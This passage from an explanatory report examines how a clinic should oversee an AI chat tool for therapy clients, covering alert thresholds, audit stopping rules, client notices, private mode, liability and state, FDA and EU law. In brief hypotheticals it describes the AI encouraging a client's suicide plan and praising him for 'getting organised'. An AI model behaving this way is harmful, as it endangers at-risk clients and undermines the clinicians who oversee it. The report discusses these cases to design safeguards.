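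Raising the threshold also requires evidence. In December, Stamatis and colleagues began requiring three flags out of four because the September rule had sent clinicians more false alarms than they could keep up with. The share of real cases among the conversations clinicians read rose from 16% to 51%. The researchers could justify the change because they had checked the 318 conversations with one or two flags and found no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate in that group was below about 0.94%.

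That check would not be enough for the clinic. It shows that every at-risk client in that group got crisis contacts, but not how many such clients there were. The clinic would want to call those clients too, so before changing the threshold it should count the useful calls that those alerts led to. If it is changing the threshold only because staff lack time, it should record that, so that nobody later mistakes the new threshold for a clinical judgement.

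### When an audit should stop a deployment

The clinic should write its stopping rules before it starts, because people who have spent months on a system will explain away a bad result. There is no established standard for such rules, so the numbers here are only a starting point.

Some failures are serious enough that the clinic should switch the AI off after a single case. If the AI encourages a client's suicide plan and no alert follows, for example, it should stay off until staff understand what went wrong.

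For less extreme misses, the clinic needs a limit, such as two missed cases a week out of 20. At that rate, reviewers who check 100 random conversations a week would expect to find about one missed case in ten weeks. They would find four or more only about 2% of the time, so finding four would be strong evidence that the software misses more than the clinic can accept.

This rule would be too weak on its own. If the software were missing six clients a week, reviewers would find four or more misses in only a little over a third of ten-week periods. It would help to add an earlier trigger: after two misses in ten weeks, the clinic could read every unflagged conversation for one week, which would take about 98 hours. If the software were missing two clients a week, this trigger would lead to a needless full review in about 27% of ten-week periods. If it were missing six, the trigger would catch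 the problem about 80% of the time, and the full week would contain about six missed cases instead of two, giving the clinic a much clearer basis for a decision.

Switching the AI off also has a downside for clients who rely on it between appointments. The clinic can first try to limit the risk, for example by again having a professional approve medication advice before it is released, or by closing the AI to clients with recent suicidal thoughts. If the clinic does switch the AI off, it should tell clients beforehand where else they can get help. It should also give one person on each shift the authority to switch the AI off without calling a meeting, much as FINRA suggests for AI agents.

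The clinic should also pause the AI if the sampling stops. When reviewers are busy, the random sample is the easiest work to postpone, because no client is waiting for it. If nobody has read it for three weeks, the clinic should close the AI to new clients until someone has caught up.

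## What clients are told, and who is responsible

A client who writes to the clinic's AI at 11 p.m. that they can't get through the night may wrongly believe that their therapist is reading, because the therapist recommended the app, the clinic's name is on it, and a reply comes within seconds. They may then wait for a call instead of ringing a crisis line.

A message such as "We have alerted your care team" can strengthen the false belief if nobody has opened the alert yet. A safer screen would show "Nobody has read this yet" next to the crisis number and keep that message until a reviewer opens the conversation.

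### What the notice has to cover

Researchers who use phone surveys to study suicidal thoughts faced this problem before it arose with AI chats. For their *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies* (2020), Nock, Kleiman and colleagues asked a panel that included clinicians, scientists, legal experts and people who had been suicidal what participants should know before agreeing to take part. Twenty-one people answered the final survey. The last column adapts their list to the clinic.

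| What participants should know | Experts in favour | What the clinic would tell clients |
|---|---|---|
| They should not rely on the monitoring to keep them safe | 100% | In an emergency, call for help and don't wait for us |
| Whether answers can trigger follow-up, including a breach of confidentiality | 100% | Some messages lead us to call you, and in rare cases someone else |
| Who has access to the data, including outside developers | 100% | The roles of everyone who may read, at the clinic and at the software company |
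| How often someone checks | 95.2% | The response windows, and when therapists usually read |
| Whom to contact in a crisis | 95.2% | Crisis numbers that work at any hour |
| Technology can fail | 95.2% | The software misses some serious messages |
| When the researchers may end someone's participation | 95.2% | When the AI pauses, and who can restart it |
| Follow-up does not automatically mean hospital | 90.5% | The same |
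| What others learn if confidentiality is breached | 90.0% | Whom we might tell, and how much |
| What monitoring and interventions take place | 76.2% | The kinds of problem the software looks for |

The last item had the least support because some of the experts feared that participants who knew the details would be harder to monitor. The clinic can keep its word list private and still tell clients that it looks for signs of suicide, violence and medication problems.

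Most of the panel (85.7%) also opposed requiring any promise from people as a condition of taking part, such as a promise to call a hotline when at high risk. They thought such promises would be hard to enforce, would not make anyone safer, and would mainly protect the institution. The clinic should therefore give clients the crisis number without making them sign a promise to use it.

A notice with the clinic's own numbers could be short:

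> You are writing to an AI. Nobody reads your messages as you send them. Software checks every message for signs of danger. If it finds any, a reviewer should open your conversation within 15 minutes and try to reach you within an hour. The software misses some messages, and we are sometimes late. If you might hurt yourself or someone else, call 988 or 911 now. Your therapist can read your conversations and usually looks at them before your appointment. Another clinician reads about one conversation in 20, picked at random, to check the software. A call from us does not automatically lead to hospital. We tell other people only if we think someone is in serious danger, and only what they need to know.

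Clients agree to many notices without reading them, so the clinic could ask one question before the first chat, "If you write at night that you are in danger, who will read it straight away?" If many clients answer "my therapist", the clinic needs to rewrite the notice.

### How fast a response to promise

Nock and colleagues' panel agreed that a research team should respond within 12 hours of learning that someone is at imminent risk. About 72% supported that limit, and 94% supported a 24-hour limit. If the software could not send alerts, the panel wanted someone to check the data at least every weekday.

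These limits are too loose for the clinic because it offers its AI as part of care, while a researcher who collects survey answers may have no treatment relationship with the participant. The panel also could not agree how to tell moderate risk from high or imminent risk, so even a precise deadline depends on a disputed judgement.

Later studies have made different promises to participants. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* (2024), investigators contacted participants within 15 minutes of a warning and called the parents if there was no answer within another 15 minutes. *SIMON* (2021) chose not to respond to risk in real time, partly because uploads depended on Wi-Fi, and instead repeatedly showed participants helplines. *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, a study protocol from December 2025, has clinicians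 available throughout the survey periods. Any of these approaches can be honest if participants know which one applies to them.

The clinic should base the response time it promises clients on its slowest responses. If it promises a call within an hour but one client in ten waits three hours, those clients may keep waiting when they would otherwise have sought help elsewhere. Anyone who sued could also use the broken promise as evidence.

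### Grow's private mode

On its resource page, Grow Therapy says Coach's private mode is for conversations that clients are "not ready to share" with their therapist yet. A client can switch it on during a conversation, and the therapist then receives only the messages flagged for safety. The pause and the alert work as usual.

Private mode therefore gives clients little more freedom to talk about suicide, because messages about suicide are the most likely to reach the therapist anyway. It is more useful for discussing an affair, a relapse into drinking or a complaint about the therapist.

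It also makes the therapist depend entirely on the detector. If the detector misses a private message, the therapist can't find it before the next appointment. If the detector passes on only the flagged message, the therapist may read "Yes, I think so" without seeing the question it answered. At the clinic, an alert could give the therapist access to that whole conversation but not to the client's other private chats.

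The word "private" needs explaining too, because company staff may still read some chats. Grow Therapy gives no figure for how many, so clients can't tell how likely staff are to read theirs.

Clients should also know how long their chats are kept. Grow deletes coach chats 60 days after care ends, though it may keep personal information longer where the law or regulators require it. Early deletion limits the damage from a leak. But if a client complains three months after care ends, the clinic may no longer be able to check what the AI told them, so it should stop deletion as soon as it learns of a serious incident.

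### Do people hold back when a professional will read?

No study appears to have compared what clients tell an AI when their therapist can and can't read the chat, but research in related settings suggests that some would hold back. Warner and colleagues (2011) found that US soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts two to four times as often in an anonymous survey as in their routine health screening after deployment. The soldiers had careers to protect, so the effect is probably smaller for therapy clients.

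In *It's Only a Computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014), people talked with an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer ran it were less afraid to disclose personal information, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person was operating it. A client who forgets that the therapist can read the conversation may similarly be more open, but this is a poor reason to leave the notice vague. The client may feel betrayed when the therapist brings up something they told the AI, and then stop confiding in either the therapist or the AI.

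Blanchard and Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent cited practical consequences outside therapy, above all being sent to hospital against their will. The line about hospital is therefore one of the most important in the notice. It has to be true, so the clinic needs to check how often its calls end in involuntary hospitalization.

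Frequent contact could have a similar effect. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* (2021) warns that contacting people every time they report self-injury may discourage them from reporting it. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the warning fits the clinic's tiers, under which a client with a familiar and stable pattern need not get a call each time.

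### What happened with school monitoring software

For years, American schools have used software to scan pupils' documents and messages. In August 2025, the Associated Press reported that a company called Gaggle had sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, about 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. One pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

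This false alarm rate is unremarkable, since the clinic expects about half of its own alerts to be false. The larger difference is in what follows an alert. Some pupils had to explain themselves to school officials, and in Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat. The clinic's reviewers read the conversation first and then ask the client how they are, so a mistake does much less harm.

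Supporters of the software cite pupils it identified in time. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, heard such accounts from school staff in 2023 but found very little evidence on whether the software prevents suicides or how it affects pupils' trust. Pupils also have less choice than the clinic's clients, because they need a school account to do their work. The clinic's clients will keep that greater choice only if those who refuse the AI get the same care as everyone else.

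### How much the therapist should see

The first argument for full visibility is that a therapist who knows the client may recognise a warning sign that the detector missed, and can also notice the AI's bad advice. Full visibility is also easy to explain, and it makes the chat part of therapy. If a client practises difficult conversations with the AI, the therapist can help with what went wrong.

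The case for limiting therapists' access is that clients may hold back if they expect their therapist to read everything they write. Clients may also need somewhere to think aloud before they are ready to discuss something. And a therapist with access to hundreds of pages may appear responsible for knowing everything in them.

Part of this disagreement is about numbers. Suppose that 20 clients a week are in serious trouble, that therapists doing their routine reading find half of the cases the detector misses, and that clients in private mode are as open as they would be if no therapist read their conversations.

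| Detector's sensitivity | Found with full visibility, if all 20 write openly | Found in private mode | Clients who would have to stay silent before private mode does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.5 | 19 | About 0.5 of 20 |
| 60% | 16 | 12 | 5 of 20 |

Full visibility adds little when the detector is good, so its benefit would be outweighed if it silenced even one client in 20, compared with a quarter of clients when the detector is poor. The clinic should therefore audit its detector before offering a private mode. The calculation leaves out the AI's errors and everything else a therapist can learn from a chat, which favour full visibility. It also leaves out timing, which favours private mode, because routine reading may come days after the client wrote.

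A reasonable default for the clinic is full visibility, with a private mode that clients can turn on for single conversations. The clinic should tell clients exactly which subjects override private mode. The random sample that staff read could include private chats with names removed, if the clinic discloses this in the notice.

### When an alert arrives and nobody reads it

Suppose nobody opens Marek's red alert until 5 p.m., and by then he has hurt himself. In a US negligence case, a court would ask whether the clinic and the therapist owed him reasonable care, whether they gave it, and whether any failure to do so caused his injury. The first is usually easy to establish, because he is their client. The other two are less certain, because courts do not appear to have ruled yet on an unread alert from a client's AI chat.

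"Nobody saw the alert" is a weak defence for an organisation that built a system to make sure someone would. The logs record when the alert arrived and when someone opened it, and the clinic's own table sets a 15-minute deadline. A therapist has a much stronger defence if they were with another client while a named duty reviewer was on shift. Causation is harder to prove, because Marek's lawyers would have to show that a call before 2.42 p.m. would probably have changed what he did.

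A clinic that recommends an AI to clients at risk would have to defend a decision not to monitor their conversations, even if it made that decision to avoid being responsible for unread alerts.

Threats to other people create a further duty. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the victim if the therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious threat to someone. Other states have since adopted different rules, with some requiring a warning and others only permitting one.

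California's current statute applies when the patient "has communicated to the psychotherapist" a serious threat against an identifiable victim. It is unclear whether telling the clinic's AI counts. The argument that it does is stronger once an alert containing the threat is in the therapist's inbox. The clinic should act as if the statute applies. A senior clinician should decide whether to warn anyone, because about nine in ten alerts for threats to others could be false.

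### Dividing responsibility

Several organisations and people could have prevented a failure like the one in Marek's case. Whoever could have done so most easily should bear most of the responsibility.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| After an update, the detector missed a plan it would have caught before | The developer, or the clinic if it knew of the update and didn't retest |
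| The alert went to a therapist on holiday | The clinic, which decides where alerts go |
| One reviewer had six red alerts due in the same hour | The clinic, which sets staffing |
| The reviewer read the alert, had time to call and didn't | The reviewer |
| The AI praised Marek for getting organised | The developer, or the clinic if reviewers had already reported similar replies |

The clinic's contract with the developer should cover these cases, above all a duty to announce updates before they take effect.

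State laws assign responsibility differently. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a licensed professional who uses AI for permitted support tasks keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* makes the professional responsible for reviewing such outputs. A clause in its consumer protection section states that the section does not make professionals liable for defects attributable to the system's developer or deployer. The clause limits only that section, so it would not protect a therapist who ignored an alert. A clinic that runs the AI may also be the deployer.

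### The reviewer who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Reviewing conversations after they happen can easily put therapists in this position. Reading all of the clinic's conversations would take 100 hours a week. If an employment contract makes therapists "responsible for their clients' AI conversations" but gives them no time to read, the clinic saves the wages for those hours by making therapists liable for conversations they haven't read.

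The risk that nobody will act unless someone is responsible, as with the Australian doctors' team alerts, is a reason to name a duty reviewer. It does not justify holding that person to account for messages the software never showed them.

Another reply is that professionals already answer for work they didn't do themselves, such as a trainee's. But a supervisor can usually choose the trainee's cases, question the trainee and stop them from practising. A therapist whose employer has bought an AI may not be able to do any of this. Coach at least lets therapists switch the AI off for a particular client.

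The objection is right about many possible systems, and the remedy is to hold reviewers responsible only for what they have the time and authority to handle. The clinic could make them answerable only for alerts that arrive during their shift, up to a manageable number, and give them authority to pause the AI. Managers would be responsible for any alerts above that number. A reviewer who has no time to read and no authority to act should refuse the role, and do so in writing.

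### State laws on AI in therapy

The United States has no federal statute on AI therapy, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts seven states with bans as of November 2026, but their laws differ greatly in what they would allow the clinic to do.

| State | In force | Main effect on a clinic with later review |
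|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Permits mental health chatbots that disclose they are AI and don't sell clients' data |
| Nevada | July 2025 | Bars clinicians from using AI in direct care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients and from detecting emotions |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Allows AI tools if the professional "reviews and approves" the services |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | Bars advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional |
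| Maine | July 2026 | Bars AI from therapeutic communication with clients |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Requires live participation by the professional in therapeutic communication |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 or January 2027 | Bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions |

The Maine entry is based on a summary by the law firm Orrick. For Rhode Island, Moen gives the earlier date, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) gives the later one. California's governor vetoed a bill on AI in psychotherapy, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

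Colorado law bars therapists from letting an AI engage in therapeutic communication unless the therapist, AI and client are interacting in real time. Its definition of "synchronous" expressly excludes reviewing an interaction afterwards. The clinic's arrangement would therefore be illegal there for therapy in the strict sense, however good its reviewers were.

But the same law exempts coaching, therapeutic homework, journaling, session preparation and similar tools, provided that they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. The exemption will be hard to apply, because a client may want both help preparing for an appointment and emotional support in one chat. The first is probably exempt, but the law's definition of therapeutic communication includes emotional support in response to distress.

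Illinois is stricter. Its exception covers self-help materials that are available to the public and don't claim to offer therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a tool reserved for a clinic's clients. The ban on letting AI "detect emotions or mental states" could even cover the software that looks for suicidal thoughts, which might remove the part of the system most likely to get clients a phone call. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. Grow doesn't offer coach in Illinois, Maine or Nevada, and doesn't give a reason on its help page.

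The Vermont General Assembly's *H.816* (2026) sets no deadline for approval. But the word "approves" suggests a decision before the client receives the service, so a clinic that only reviews afterwards would be taking a risk. Private parties can sue companies that break the law. A state advisory council must recommend further rules by 15 January 2027.

Under the Illinois and Colorado laws, accepting broad terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters does not count as consent. The formal consent rules apply to recording or transcribing therapy sessions, but the clinic would do well to use the same standard for AI chats. In Colorado, a therapist may not deny therapy to a client who refuses or later withdraws consent. Colorado also forbids misleading users into thinking that their data has protection comparable to therapist–client confidentiality, so the clinic needs to be careful about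 marking a button "private".

### The FDA and the EU

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition, but generally leaves low-risk wellness products alone. The company therefore invites FDA review if it calls its chatbot a treatment for depression, but usually not if it calls it a coach. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device.

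FDA clearance doesn't determine whether state law allows a product either. Vermont allows a cleared product that a professional prescribes or recommends. Colorado exempts FDA-authorised products only if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders, which seems to exclude any product cleared to treat one.

In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This comes close to answering the crumple zone objection, because the law requires overseers to have the power to intervene.

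These duties don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it updated in October 2026, the rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A therapy chatbot that counts as a medical device would probably fall under the later date, and a simple wellness chatbot may not be high-risk. Later review could be part of the oversight, but someone would also need a way to stop the system while clients are using it.

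The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI was not postponed and has generally applied since 2 August 2026, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains.

### Lawyers who supervise AI

The American Bar Association, whose model rules most US states have adapted, said in Formal Opinion 512 (2024) that lawyers remain responsible for work they do with generative AI. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. Before entering a client's confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs, a lawyer must get the client's informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

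The opinion also draws on Model Rule 5.3, which covers the supervision of assistants who aren't lawyers. Under that rule, a supervising lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer knew of it in time to avoid or limit the harm and did nothing. Managers must also make reasonable efforts to have safeguards in place. By analogy, a reviewer at the clinic who reads an alert and ignores it breaks the first duty. If nobody reads the alert because nobody was on shift, the managers have broken the second.

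### Can the clinic bill for review?

A clinic usually can't bill for the time a clinician spends reading a client's chats between appointments. In the US, the standard psychotherapy codes pay for time with the client, so this reading is part of the clinic's overheads. Since 2025, Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has paid for monthly time spent managing a patient's use of certain digital mental health treatments. The treatment device must have FDA clearance, and the clinician must communicate with the patient at least once that month. Private insurers set their own rules.

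To bill Medicare for reviewing the chats, a Colorado clinic would need an AI cleared as a treatment, but the state exempts an AI from live supervision only if it doesn't treat anyone.
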